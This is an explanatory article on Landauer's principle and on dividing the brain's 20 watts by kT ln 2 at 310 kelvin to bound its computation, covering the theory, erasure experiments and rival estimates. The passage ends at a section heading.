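# Landauer's limit at body temperature as an upper bound on brain computation

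## The question and the quantities behind it

The human brain runs on about 20 watts at about 310 kelvin. Under Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, any device at that temperature must release a certain minimum of heat for each bit of information it erases. The brain can therefore erase no more than about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. People often quote this figure loosely as 10^21 or 10^22 and treat it as an upper bound on how much computing the brain can do.

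Landauer's limit is appealing because it bounds the brain's computation without a theory of how the brain computes. Neuroscientists disagree about which features of a nerve cell matter to thought and which only support the cell, so any estimate built from those features is open to the same disagreement. The Landauer bound needs only the brain's power consumption and temperature. However, it limits bit erasures, while the question of how large a computer would match the brain is about arithmetic operations, and converting one to the other takes further argument.

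### Energy, temperature and bits

A joule is roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, and a watt is one joule per second. Most published figures for the brain's power use lie between 10 and 20 watts, according to Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith used 20 watts, the cautious choice for an upper bound. That is enough to run a dim light bulb and comes to about 410 kilocalories a day.

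Absolute temperature, T, is measured in kelvins from the coldest possible state. Body temperature, 37 °C, is about 310 kelvin. Multiplying T by Boltzmann's constant, k, gives kT, the natural unit for the energy of random molecular motion. At 310 kelvin, kT is 4.28 × 10^-21 joules. Molecules in the brain exchange about this much energy whenever they collide, so a signal has to be distinguishable from this random motion.

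A bit is the information that settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives. Settling a choice among eight takes three bits, since 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Entropy applies the same kind of counting to matter. The molecules in a glass of water can be arranged in an enormous number of ways that look the same, and the water's entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of that number. If the number of arrangements doubles, the entropy rises by k ln 2, which is the physical counterpart of one bit.

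Erasing a bit removes the information about which of two values it held, as when a machine resets a memory cell to 0 whether it contained 0 or 1. This reduces two possible states to one, which lowers the cell's entropy. The second law of thermodynamics forbids total entropy from falling, so the surroundings must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum is the Landauer limit, which is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature.

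### Neurons, spikes and floating-point operations

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in electrical and chemical signals. A neuron keeps different concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions inside and outside its membrane, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels open, ions flow in, and a brief pulse, called a spike or action potential, runs down a long fibre called the axon. At the end of the axon, the spike reaches synapses, the junctions with other neurons, where it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the voltage in the next cell. A human brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

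Pumps in the membrane then move the ions back, powered by ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. Breaking down one ATP molecule releases about 25 kT, roughly 36 times the Landauer limit. By Carlsmith's figures, the whole brain can use at most about 2 × 10^20 ATP molecules per second.

Computers do much of their arithmetic on floating-point numbers, which are stored as significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers, and FLOP/s is how many a machine performs per second. Nvidia's V100, a graphics processor launched in 2017, reaches about 10^14 FLOP/s on 300 watts.

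Scientific simulation has traditionally used 64 bits per number and graphics 32, while AI developers have moved to 16, 8 and even 4, because neural networks can work with less precise numbers and short ones take fewer resources to store and multiply. A 4-bit number can take 16 values, an 8-bit number 256, and a 64-bit number about 1.8 × 10^19. An ordinary operation on long numbers erases more bits than one on short numbers, so the same limit on erasures allows fewer operations on long numbers.

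### Why forecasters wanted a number

Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, two early forecasters of AI, asked when computer hardware would equal the brain and built their predictions around the answer. Both recognised the objection that hardware does nothing without the right software. With machine learning, the objection became that training a system takes far more computing than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train.

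The two quantities are related, however, and this gave brain estimates a new use. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, used the brain's computing speed, taken from Carlsmith's work, as one input to a forecast of when it would become feasible to train various kinds of AI systems. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the forecast the landmark of the early 2020s but judged its central date, in the 2050s, no longer plausible. According to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply, the later forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discarded the brain-based figures and used his own estimates.

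Carlsmith approached the question in four ways. The mechanistic method adds up the FLOP/s needed to model neurons and synapses closely enough to reproduce what the brain can do. The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work machines can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method combines the brain's energy supply with a physical limit derived from Landauer's principle. The communication method compares the brain's capacity to move information with that of computers of known speed.

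Carlsmith put most weight on the mechanistic method. The shorter summary, Carlsmith (2020), *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, assumes that each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The result depends heavily on that allowance. Someone who thinks the chemistry inside each synapse matters will want a much larger one, and there is no natural level of detail at which to stop. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10^43 FLOP/s.

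A physical limit could rule out the highest estimates in this range without settling the biology, but only if the limit is low enough. Carlsmith cites a calculation by the physicist Seth Lloyd that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations per second, in a state resembling a thermonuclear explosion. That limit is too high to help, since no one doubts that the brain falls short of it. The Landauer limit is low enough to exclude some proposed estimates, provided that erasures can stand in for FLOPs.

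### From a biological cost to a physical minimum

Dividing the brain's power by the energy of a single operation is an older idea than this use of Landauer's principle. Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started with the brain's consumption of about 25 watts and reduced it to 10, reasoning that much of the energy does no useful computing. Merkle's basic operation was a nerve impulse's jump from one node of Ranvier to the next. These nodes are gaps, about a millimetre apart, in the fatty insulating sheath around many axons.

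Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which then has to recharge, so the energy per jump can be calculated as for a small capacitor. Merkle put the capacitance of one node and its insulated stretch at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the effective voltage at 0.11 volts. Half the capacitance times the square of the voltage is about 5 × 10^-15 joules. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

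The weakest step in the argument is converting jumps into computation. Merkle reasoned that a person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for the signal to cross at most 100 synapses at a millisecond each. The signal travels perhaps 100 millimetres in that time, so there is about one synapse per millimetre, or one per jump. Two other estimates gave some support. Multiplying the number of synapses by a firing rate of 10 per second gave 10^16 operations per second, and scaling up from the retina gave 10^12 to 10^14. Merkle settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

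Merkle's figure is an upper bound only if nerve impulses are the right thing to count. If a process that uses less energy does part of the computation, in the branches of a neuron or among the molecules at a synapse, then the brain could be doing more than 2 × 10^15 operations per second on the same 10 watts. Dividing the brain's power by the Landauer limit avoids this problem for erasures, because no mechanism at body temperature, known or unknown, can keep erasing bits with less energy. The resulting bound is much looser. One of Merkle's jumps uses about 1.7 million times the Landauer limit, and that factor accounts for nearly all of the gap between 2 × 10^15 and 7 × 10^21. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes such limits as "conceptual yardsticks" that lie far beyond current hardware.

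Few people have calculated a Landauer bound for the whole brain. *The thermodynamic cost of fast thought* (de Castro 2012) models quick, automatic thinking as a machine working at the limit and arrives at about 10^23 "perceptual operations" per second. If each operation erased one bit, that rate would need about 300 watts, roughly fifteen times the brain's 20 watts, so the figure cannot serve as a ceiling. *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) made the calculation in the form people now quote, dividing 20 watts by the Landauer limit, and got 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. This is too high by a little more than a factor of two because Sandberg used too small a value for the limit. Carlsmith, who found only these two earlier attempts, corrected the value, treated the calculation as a separate method, and asked more than 30 experts about this and the other methods.

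### Could erase, does erase, would match

Discussions of the bound often run together three quantities that have little to do with one another.

The maximum rate at which the brain could erase bits depends only on its power and temperature. This erasure ceiling is about 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second before rounding, and it would be the same for anything else that dissipates 20 watts at body temperature.

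The brain may erase far fewer bits than Landauer's limit permits at 20 watts, depending on how it works. Sandberg made a rough estimate from the information lost in chaotic dynamics. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow until an observer with instruments of fixed precision can no longer work out where the system started, and this loss can be measured in bits. Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf had calculated it for networks of a simple model neuron and found roughly one bit per neuron per spike. With 100 billion neurons firing about once a second, the brain would lose 10^11 bits per second through spiking, less than a ten-billionth of the maximum. The estimate rests on one simplified model and leaves out the chemistry of synapses, and Sandberg called the resulting bound on energy very weak.

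How many FLOP/s would *match* what the brain does is another question, because a different machine would be doing the same tasks, perhaps in another way. Carlsmith points out that multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a great many spikes and a good deal of energy, while a computer does it in one FLOP. Carlsmith was looking for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough, given the right software, and compares this to planning a bridge by studying an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, 100,000 bricks will do, but a better design might need far fewer. If the old bridge is steel, there may be no single number of bricks "equivalent" to it.

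The number of bits a brain erases does not measure how much it computes, since it could erase few bits and still compute a lot. Landauer's limit applies to operations that discard information, and *Thermodynamic cost of inference and learning in physical neural networks* (2025) points out that it does not directly constrain continuous analogue computation. In the idealised networks that paper analyses, a physical system settles into its answer, and this requires no work if it happens slowly enough.

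*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) merges the three quantities. It starts from an estimate that the brain's maximum computing power is 6.24 × 10^18 double-precision operations per second. It assumes that each operation erases 128 bits, for two 64-bit numbers, and calculates that the Landauer limit at 37 °C would then require 2.37 watts. Since it attributes about 3 watts of the brain's consumption to computing and communication, it concludes that the brain works within a factor of 1.26 of the physical limit. But the figure of 128 erasures comes from how digital computers multiply, and the calculation doesn't show that neurons erase close to that many bits. Sandberg's count of the bits neurons do erase puts the brain about eleven orders of magnitude from the limit.

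## What Landauer's principle says and what supports it

Every version of the brain calculation depends on Landauer's figure of kT ln 2 of heat for each erased bit. Charles Bennett, who became the principle's best-known defender, explains the reasoning in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011, first published in 2003). Landauer divided a computer's physical state into the part that holds the data, such as whether a magnetised spot points up or down, and everything else, which is mostly the random motion of atoms. The laws of motion never merge two detailed states of an isolated system into one. So when a program merges two logical states, the difference between them has to pass into the part that holds no data, where it usually ends up as heat.

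### A particle in a double well

The simplest memory for working this out is a single particle that can sit in either of two wells separated by a barrier. The left well stands for 0 and the right for 1. If the barrier is many kT high, collisions with the surrounding molecules almost never carry the particle across, so the memory keeps its bit. *Thermodynamic and Logical Reversibilities Revisited* (Sagawa, 2013) also treats an idealised version in which the wells are the two halves of a box divided by a thin wall.

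If the particle is equally likely to be in either half, that uncertainty contributes k ln 2 to the memory's entropy. A reset must leave the particle on the left wherever it started, which reduces this contribution to zero, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy Q/T when they absorb heat Q, so Q is at least kT ln 2.

A slow enough procedure reaches this minimum. Pulling out the wall takes no work and lets the particle move through the whole box. A piston then pushes in from the right until only the left half remains. A single particle in a volume V exerts an average pressure of kT/V. Adding up pressure times change in volume, from V down to V/2, gives work of kT ln V − kT ln (V/2) = kT ln 2. The particle's average energy depends only on the temperature, which has not changed, so all of that work leaves the box as heat.

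### Biased bits and logic gates

The same argument works for any number of logical states with any probabilities. The general form is:

minimum heat = kT × (H before − H after)

Here H is the Shannon entropy, the sum of −p ln p over the logical states, where p is the probability of each state. Because the logarithm is natural, H is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. Resetting a cell with N equally likely states takes at least kT ln N of energy.

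A bit that is 0 nine times out of ten has an entropy of −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.325 nats, or 0.47 bits. Resetting it releases at least 0.325 kT of heat, less than half the minimum for an evenly balanced bit. To reach this minimum, the operator first slides the wall until the left compartment fills nine-tenths of the box. Usually the particle is on the left and does work by pushing the wall. Occasionally it is on the right, and the operator has to do work to compress it. On average the slide yields 0.368 kT of work. Removing the wall and compressing the particle into the left half then takes 0.693 kT, so the net work is 0.325 kT. An operator who ignores the bias and skips the slide must do the full 0.693 kT of work.

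The formula also covers logic gates, the elementary circuits of a digital computer. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. Two random inputs carry two bits. The output is 1 three times out of four, so it carries 0.81 bits, and a device that discards the inputs loses 1.19 bits. An XOR gate outputs 1 when its inputs differ, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.

| Operation | Fall in entropy (bits) | Minimum heat (kT) | Minimum heat at 310 K (joules) |
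|---|---|---|---|
| Reset an evenly balanced bit | 1 | 0.693 | 2.97 × 10^-21 |
| Reset a 90/10 bit | 0.47 | 0.325 | 1.39 × 10^-21 |
| OR of two random bits, inputs discarded | 1.19 | 0.824 | 3.53 × 10^-21 |
| XOR of two random bits, inputs discarded | 1 | 0.693 | 2.97 × 10^-21 |
| NOT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy a bit onto a blank cell | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the two wells are alike. If the 0 well is roomier than the 1 well, a particle moving from 1 to 0 gains entropy inside the well, so the surroundings have to absorb less. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with a lopsided double well in which erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work on average. But by Sagawa's bounds, writing new data into such a cell requires more work by the same amount, so lopsided wells give no net benefit in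 a memory that is in continual use.

Entropy can also leave a memory in forms other than heat. The same review describes a theoretical scheme in which erasure uses up the angular momentum of a collection of spinning particles. A device built this way would need a steady supply of aligned spins, and realigning them also takes resources.

### Two meanings of "reversible"

An operation is logically reversible if its input can be recovered from its output. NOT is logically reversible, but a reset is not, and neither is OR if its inputs are discarded. A physical process is thermodynamically reversible if it leaves the total entropy of the system and its surroundings unchanged. Logical reversibility concerns which state leads to which, whereas thermodynamic reversibility concerns how the probabilities of all the states change over time. David Wolpert's *Overview of Information Theory, Computer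 Science Theory, and Stochastic Thermodynamics* (2019) describes the belief that the two properties always occur together as a common misperception that grew out of the work of Landauer and Bennett.

The slow reset in the box is logically irreversible, because a final 0 could have come from either starting value. But it is thermodynamically reversible, because the memory loses exactly as much entropy as the surroundings gain. Running it backwards means starting with the particle on the left, letting it push the piston out slowly, and putting the wall back in. The box absorbs kT ln 2 of heat and does the same amount of work. The particle is then equally likely to be on either side, as it was before the reset, but its position no longer depends on the original bit.

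Although the slow reset is reversible, it still releases kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings and requires an input of work.

Maroney (2018), in *The (absence of a) relationship between thermodynamic and logical reversibility*, argues that neither kind of reversibility implies the other. An example in Maroney's longer work, *Information and Entropy in Quantum Theory*, takes the particle through compression and expansion in turn. The box and its surroundings end in the same thermodynamic state they started in, but the particle's final position is independent of where it began. The old bit is lost with no net release of heat. This agrees with the general formula because the cell's uncertainty is one bit both before and after. The limit applies to lowering uncertainty, which scrambling a bit does not do. A machine that captured the work from each expansion could therefore use it for the next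 reset, so strictly speaking the erasure ceiling limits the net fall in uncertainty, but an ordinary noisy component captures no such work.

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of entropy. *Generalising Landauer's Principle*, also by Maroney, compares three. If entropy is defined for each logical state separately, without counting uncertainty about which state the device is in, a deterministic operation that merges states is thermodynamically irreversible. If that uncertainty counts, as it does in Sagawa's treatment, every logical operation has a thermodynamically reversible implementation.

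Devices can also give off more heat than physics requires. Bennett's example is resetting a bit whose value earlier steps have already fixed. The bit's entropy is zero, so the minimum heat is zero too. But a standard reset pulls out the wall, lets the particle spread into the empty half without doing any work, and then uses kT ln 2 of work to push it back. Ordinary computers do this constantly, because each value in a deterministic calculation follows from the starting data. Running at a finite speed also wastes some heat, even for a NOT gate or a copy.

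### Copying and moving a bit

Copying a bit onto a cell known to hold 0 has no minimum heat, because it merges no states. Suppose the first cell holds an unknown bit, the second holds 0, and a gate flips the second whenever the first holds 1. The pair 00 stays 00, and the pair 10 becomes 11. The second cell is now as uncertain as the first, but the two always match, so the pair still has two possible states and its entropy has not changed.

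Applying the gate again clears the second cell, also with no minimum energy dissipation, because the first cell still holds the information. Moving a bit means copying it, then clearing the original with the new copy as the reference. Copying has to dissipate energy only if it overwrites unknown data in the target cell.

Bennett thinks the main lesson of the principle is that copying information, unlike erasing it, has no minimum energy requirement. Physicists including John von Neumann and Léon Brillouin had believed that every measurement, copy or logical step must dissipate about kT of energy. Living cells provide a counterexample. When an enzyme transcribes DNA into RNA, it copies a sequence through chemical reactions that Bennett describes as reversible in practice. The erasure ceiling therefore doesn't limit how many bits neurons can copy or pass along, as long as they do not overwrite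 anything.

### Watching one bit disappear

The principle went untested for about fifty years because the heat from one erased bit is very hard to detect directly. Physicists eventually measured it indirectly by filming the particle that stores the bit. They used the particle's path and the known forces acting on it to calculate the work done on it and the heat it gave off.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives a full account of an experiment first published in 2012. The memory was a silica bead two micrometres across, suspended in water. A laser beam switched between two points about a micrometre apart, 10,000 times a second, creating two wells that could hold the bead. At high laser power the barrier between them was more than 8 kT, and the bead would typically have stayed in its well for about 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the team lowered the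 barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the water so that its drag pushed the bead towards the 0 well, and raised the barrier again. The bead started in each well equally often, and the procedure was the same either way.

The longer the push lasted, the less heat the bead gave off. Extrapolating to an infinitely slow push gave 0.72 kT, close to the predicted 0.693 kT. The bead sometimes ended up in the wrong place, and this average excludes those runs. The individual measurements have error bars of 0.15 kT. The team also left out the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which was about a tenth of the Landauer limit in simulations.

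With the weakest push, spread over 40 seconds, only about 80 percent of runs succeeded. Unreliable erasure removes less uncertainty, so at that success rate the general formula gives a minimum of only 0.19 kT. The average over all the runs, including the failed ones, was 0.26 kT, still above that minimum.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, achieved complete erasure. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres across, a computer calculated the force a double well would exert there, and electrodes applied that force. Because the double well existed only in software, the team could give it any shape, and they set the barrier at 13 kT. Very slow erasure took 0.71 ± 0.03 kT of work.

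Their control experiment is at least as informative. The team lowered and raised the barrier as before but left out the tilt that drives the particle to one side. The particle then finished in either well at random, so there were two possible states before and two after. The work fell to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. Since the procedure was otherwise almost the same, the work needed for erasure must come from merging the two states.

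In both experiments, some individual runs released less heat than the limit, and a few even absorbed heat, because random collisions pushed the particle in the right direction. The second law applies to the average over many runs, and at around 10^21 erasures per second these fluctuations would almost completely cancel out.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe later tests on very different hardware:

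- A tiny vibrating lever, or cantilever, reached the limit with high precision in about 100 milliseconds, where earlier work had needed 30 seconds. Faster operation warmed the lever and raised the cost.
- Magnetic dots several hundred nanometres wide used up to a thousand times the limit, mainly because of flaws in their shape and uneven magnetisation. Simulated or measured values came closer to the limit as the dots shrank.
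- Experiments with a molecular magnet, a trapped calcium ion, nuclear spins and a superconducting circuit tested erasure in quantum systems, and the bound held in each.

These experiments show that devices can get close to kT ln 2 and that the known methods do not go below it. They cannot show that no method ever will; that conclusion depends on the second law. The measurements also leave out the energy used by the laser, camera and computer, which is vastly more than the particle uses. Jun and colleagues count only the energy exchanged between the particle and its surroundings, as a test of the principle should, but a working machine would also need energy to run its controls.

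### An OR gate that runs below the limit

*Sub kBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate* (López-Suárez, Neri and Gammaitoni, 2015) describes an experiment that looks like a counterexample to Landauer's principle. The experiment used an OR gate built from a silicon nitride cantilever 200 micrometres long, with two electrical probes near its tip. A voltage on either or both probes bends the cantilever, which represents an output of 1. An observer cannot tell from the cantilever's position alone whether the first probe or the second was on. The gate therefore seems to lose information, yet it gave off well under kT of heat when run slowly. The estimate for a related gate made from two cantilevers was 0.31 kT.

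The team concluded that irreversible logic requires no minimum energy, but did not claim to have broken the limit on resetting a memory. Their cantilever springs back as soon as the voltages go off. They acknowledged that storing the result would take a separate memory, and that resetting it might require the usual kT ln 2.

Cattaneo and Leporini (2017), in *A discussion about LNG Experiment*, argue that the gate loses no information. While the cantilever is bent, the voltages that bent it are still on the probes, so the complete device holds both inputs as well as the output. On this description the gate is logically reversible, and Landauer's principle requires no heat. This seems right, and it implies that the 0.82 kT in the table above would have to be released when a machine keeps the output and discards inputs that nothing else records.

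Kish (2016), in *Comments on "sub-kBT micro-electromechanical irreversible logic gate"*, objects that the logic-gate experiment measured friction in the cantilever but left out the energy lost in charging and discharging the input electrode. Charging an electrode through a resistance turns as much energy into heat as the electrode stores, and discharging it wastes the stored energy too. The voltage must also be high enough that thermal noise rarely flips the bit. Kish estimates the minimum loss at about kT ln(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable probability of error. For the error rates expected of modern chips, this is 70 to 100 kT.

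Kish also disagrees with Landauer, however, and argues that writing data and running gates always dissipate energy, while erasure sometimes doesn't. Bennett had already rejected the idea that every operation must dissipate energy, pointing to theoretical designs for computers whose heat per step falls towards zero as they run more slowly. Whether such designs could work reliably is a question about practical energy requirements. If Kish is right about those requirements, a device made of the gates Kish describes would perform far fewer operations on 20 watts than the Landauer limit alone would suggest.

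### Norton, Earman and Maxwell's demon

The longest dispute over the principle grew out of a thought experiment that James Clerk Maxwell proposed in 1867. A being, later known as Maxwell's demon, works a small door between two chambers of gas and sorts the fast molecules from the slow. One chamber becomes hot and the other cold without any work, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics. In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced this to a single molecule in a box. The demon finds out which half holds the molecule, lets it push a piston toward the other half, and so turns kT ln 2 of heat into work.

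According to Bennett, the demon gains no net work because it has to clear its memory. After each cycle the memory holds a random bit, and erasing that bit for the next cycle dissipates at least kT ln 2 of energy, which cancels the work gained.

John Earman and John Norton, two philosophers of physics, objected that this explains nothing. If the demon obeys the second law, it must fail, and the argument about memory is unnecessary. If it does not obey the law, a principle that depends on the law cannot be used to show that it fails. Bennett conceded that they objected "with some justice", but defended the principle as a way of teaching where in the cycle energy must be dissipated.

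Earman and Norton also described a demon that seems never to erase anything. Its program has one routine for a molecule on the left and another for a molecule on the right. The right-hand routine ends by switching the memory from R to L, which should not have to release heat because the memory's content is known at that point. Bennett replied that both routines then return to the same first instruction. A machine at that instruction could have come from either routine, so two logical states have merged, and this merging must release heat.

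The philosopher Orly Shenker proposed a set of gears in which a single turn returns a part to its neutral position from either side. Bennett answered that real gears need some slack. When the two paths join, the part suddenly has twice as much room to rattle in, just as the particle does when the wall comes out of the box. Squeezing the part back into its original range takes at least kT ln 2 of work.

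Norton also has a deeper objection. In *Eaters of the Lotus*, Norton (2005) calls the principle vaguely formulated and says that its proofs sometimes misapply statistical mechanics. Norton's web page *Maxwell demon* traces the error to "illicit canonical ensembles". When a memory cell holds an unknown bit, a wall keeps the particle in one half of the box, but the standard derivation gives the cell the same entropy as one whose particle can move through both halves. Norton accepts that familiar erasure procedures create entropy, but attributes this to removing the wall, which lets the particle spread out irreversibly. Norton argues that nobody has shown that every possible erasure procedure must include such a step.

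The argument continues. In *Too Good to Be True* (2026), Norton describes the successes of the information-based approach as "merely tendentious relabeling of mundane thermodynamics". He restates the case for a general audience in *Thermodynamics not Information and Computation defeats Maxwell's Demon* (2026).

For the brain, the problem about demons doesn't matter. Brains obey the second law, and a limit that follows from that law is exactly what the calculation needs. Norton's complaint about the derivation matters more, because a cheaper way of erasing bits would raise the ceiling. The best answer to it is a proof by the physicists David Reeb and Michael Wolf, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues set out. It does not assume the second law. It assumes only that the surroundings start at a definite temperature, that they start out uncorrelated with the memory, and that the two evolve together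 under the ordinary laws of quantum mechanics. Then:

heat / kT = fall in the memory's entropy + correlation created + disturbance of the surroundings

The last two terms cannot be negative, so the average heat is at least kT times the fall in entropy. The entropy in this equation depends only on the probabilities of the memory's states, so the result holds whether or not it counts as thermodynamic entropy. The result also applies to any procedure that meets the conditions, whether or not the procedure involves removing a wall.

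The assumption that a bit is uncorrelated with its surroundings is the one that can fail. If the surroundings already hold information about the bit, erasing it can take less energy, much as clearing one of two identical copies takes none. The simple bound also fails temporarily in some theoretical models where a memory interacts repeatedly with surroundings that retain traces of earlier contact. A modified bound that accounts for the correlations does hold. To get around the limit this way, a brain would need usable records of its discarded bits in the surrounding tissue, and would have to use them each time it erased a bit.

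## Dividing 20 watts by kT ln 2 at 310 kelvin

With the numbers written out, the Landauer limit at body temperature is:

1.380649 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.6931 = 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit

Dividing the brain's 20 watts by this gives the erasure ceiling in bits per second:

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10^-21) = 6.7 × 10^21

A device working at this rate could wipe a one-terabyte disk about 800 million times a second.

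### Why published figures range from 10^21 to 10^22

Much of the disagreement comes from rounding. Carlsmith rounds the limit to 3 × 10^-21 joules and the answer to 7 × 10^21. As a bare power of ten, 6.7 × 10^21 becomes 10^21 if the 6.7 is dropped, or 10^22 if it is rounded to the nearest power. Carlsmith used 10^22 when putting the calculation to physicists, so that figure appears in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020). Using 10^21 understates the upper bound almost sevenfold, while using 10^22 overstates it by about half.

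Some figures near 10^21 come from different calculations. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) divides only the 3.663 watts it assigns to electrical spikes in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and gets just over 1.2 × 10^21 operations per second. Carlsmith also gives 10^21, but in FLOP/s, counting eight erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers.

Sandberg's higher figure of 1.6 × 10^22 rests on a limit of 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, which is too low by a factor of about 2.3. The size of the error suggests that the calculation used the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm, which is 2.303 times as large. Using the base-10 logarithm, 0.301, gives a limit of 1.29 × 10^-21 joules, and dividing 20 watts by that gives 1.55 × 10^22, which rounds to the published figure. Sandberg's paper states the formula correctly as kT ln 2, so the slip was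 probably in the arithmetic.

### How much of the power counts

The ceiling is proportional to the power, so a brain that used 10 watts could erase half as many bits. Ten watts is at the bottom of the usual range. National Geographic's *You're a Dim Bulb* traced the figure to the early twentieth-century poet and essayist Paul Valéry. Bill Leonard, an expert on human brain evolution at Northwestern University, told the magazine it looked close to correct but perhaps a bit low. At the other end, Merkle's starting figure of 25 watts would raise the ceiling by a quarter.

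The share of the total that goes to computing is harder to estimate. Carlsmith cites loose estimates that 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to tasks other than signalling, such as keeping cells alive. Another estimate is that spikes use 17 percent of the energy in grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies and synapses. Some of the energy used by spikes moves information from place to place, and there is no minimum amount of heat that moving a bit must release. Deducting both shares from 20 watts leaves 8.6 watts. This deducts too much, because spikes use a much smaller share of the energy in white matter, which consists mainly of axons.

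Sandberg quotes a narrower breakdown by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie. Spiking takes about 13 percent of the brain's energy. Moving calcium and releasing and recycling the chemicals at synapses together take about 1 percent. Maintaining the resting voltage takes 28 percent in neurons and 10 percent in glia, the brain's other main cell type. Counting only spikes and synaptic release would leave 2.8 of the 20 watts to divide by kT ln 2.

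*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* reaches a similar figure another way. It divides 15 to 20 watts into about 3 for computing and communication, about 9 for maintaining body temperature, and 3 to 8 for other processes. Counting the 9 watts separately is hard to justify, because nearly all the energy the brain uses becomes heat, whatever it is used for first. But the choice of which watts to count greatly affects claims about efficiency. In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) put the brain's energy efficiency at up to 79 percent relative to Landauer's limit, which is 2.37 watts divided by 3. Dividing by the full 20 watts would give 12 percent.

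| Choice of inputs | Ceiling (bits per second) | Relative to 20 W at 310 K |
|---|---|---|
| 20 W at 310 K | 6.7 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 25 W | 8.4 × 10^21 | 1.25 |
| 10 W | 3.4 × 10^21 | 0.5 |
| 20 W less 40% for non-signalling tasks | 4.0 × 10^21 | 0.6 |
| 20 W less 40%, and 17% for spikes | 2.9 × 10^21 | 0.43 |
| Cortical spikes only, 3.663 W | 1.2 × 10^21 | 0.18 |
| Spikes and synaptic release only, 2.8 W | 9.4 × 10^20 | 0.14 |
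| 20 W, heat released at 20 °C | 7.1 × 10^21 | 1.06 |
| 20 W, heat released at 0 °C | 7.7 × 10^21 | 1.13 |

None of these choices alone changes the result by a factor of ten. Combining the lowest total, 10 watts, with the smallest share, 14 percent, does, and gives a ceiling of 4.7 × 10^20 bit erasures per second. This assumes that the voltage a neuron maintains between spikes plays no part in computing, although incoming signals act by changing that voltage.

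An upper bound should use the full 20 watts, because any deduction depends on a view about which processes compute, and the Landauer calculation is meant to avoid relying on one. Two of the reduced estimates, for example, make incompatible assumptions about where erasure happens. The 8.6-watt estimate excludes the energy used by spikes because spikes carry messages, while the 3.663-watt estimate counts only that energy.

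### Which temperature applies

In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, explains why the brain's minimum energy for erasing a bit depends on body temperature, even though the surrounding air is usually cooler. Temperature determines how much energy must accompany each unit of entropy that leaves a system, and the relevant temperature is that of whatever receives the entropy. For the brain, this means the blood and the skull, which are close to 310 kelvin. The heat passes from the skin to the air only later, so cooler air doesn't lower the minimum.

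The brain also contains a lot of matter that holds no data and could absorb some entropy for a while. But that matter has a finite capacity and the brain never stops working, so the entropy must eventually leave. Riedel makes the same point about a cold reservoir inside the head. There isn't one, and if there were, the brain would quickly use it up.

Blood warms slightly as it carries the heat away. Sandberg puts the flow through the brain at 750 to 1,000 millilitres a minute. A litre of blood takes up roughly 4,000 joules for each degree it warms, so 20 watts would warm the blood by 0.3 to 0.4 degrees. This changes the ceiling by about 0.1 percent.

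Even if the outside air were the right choice, it would make little difference, as the table shows. Raising the ceiling tenfold would require surroundings at 31 kelvin, far colder than liquid nitrogen. Riedel says another temperature would matter only if the brain did something "very exotic", such as using electromagnetic waves to reach cold surroundings outside the body.

### The ceiling for one neuron and one synapse

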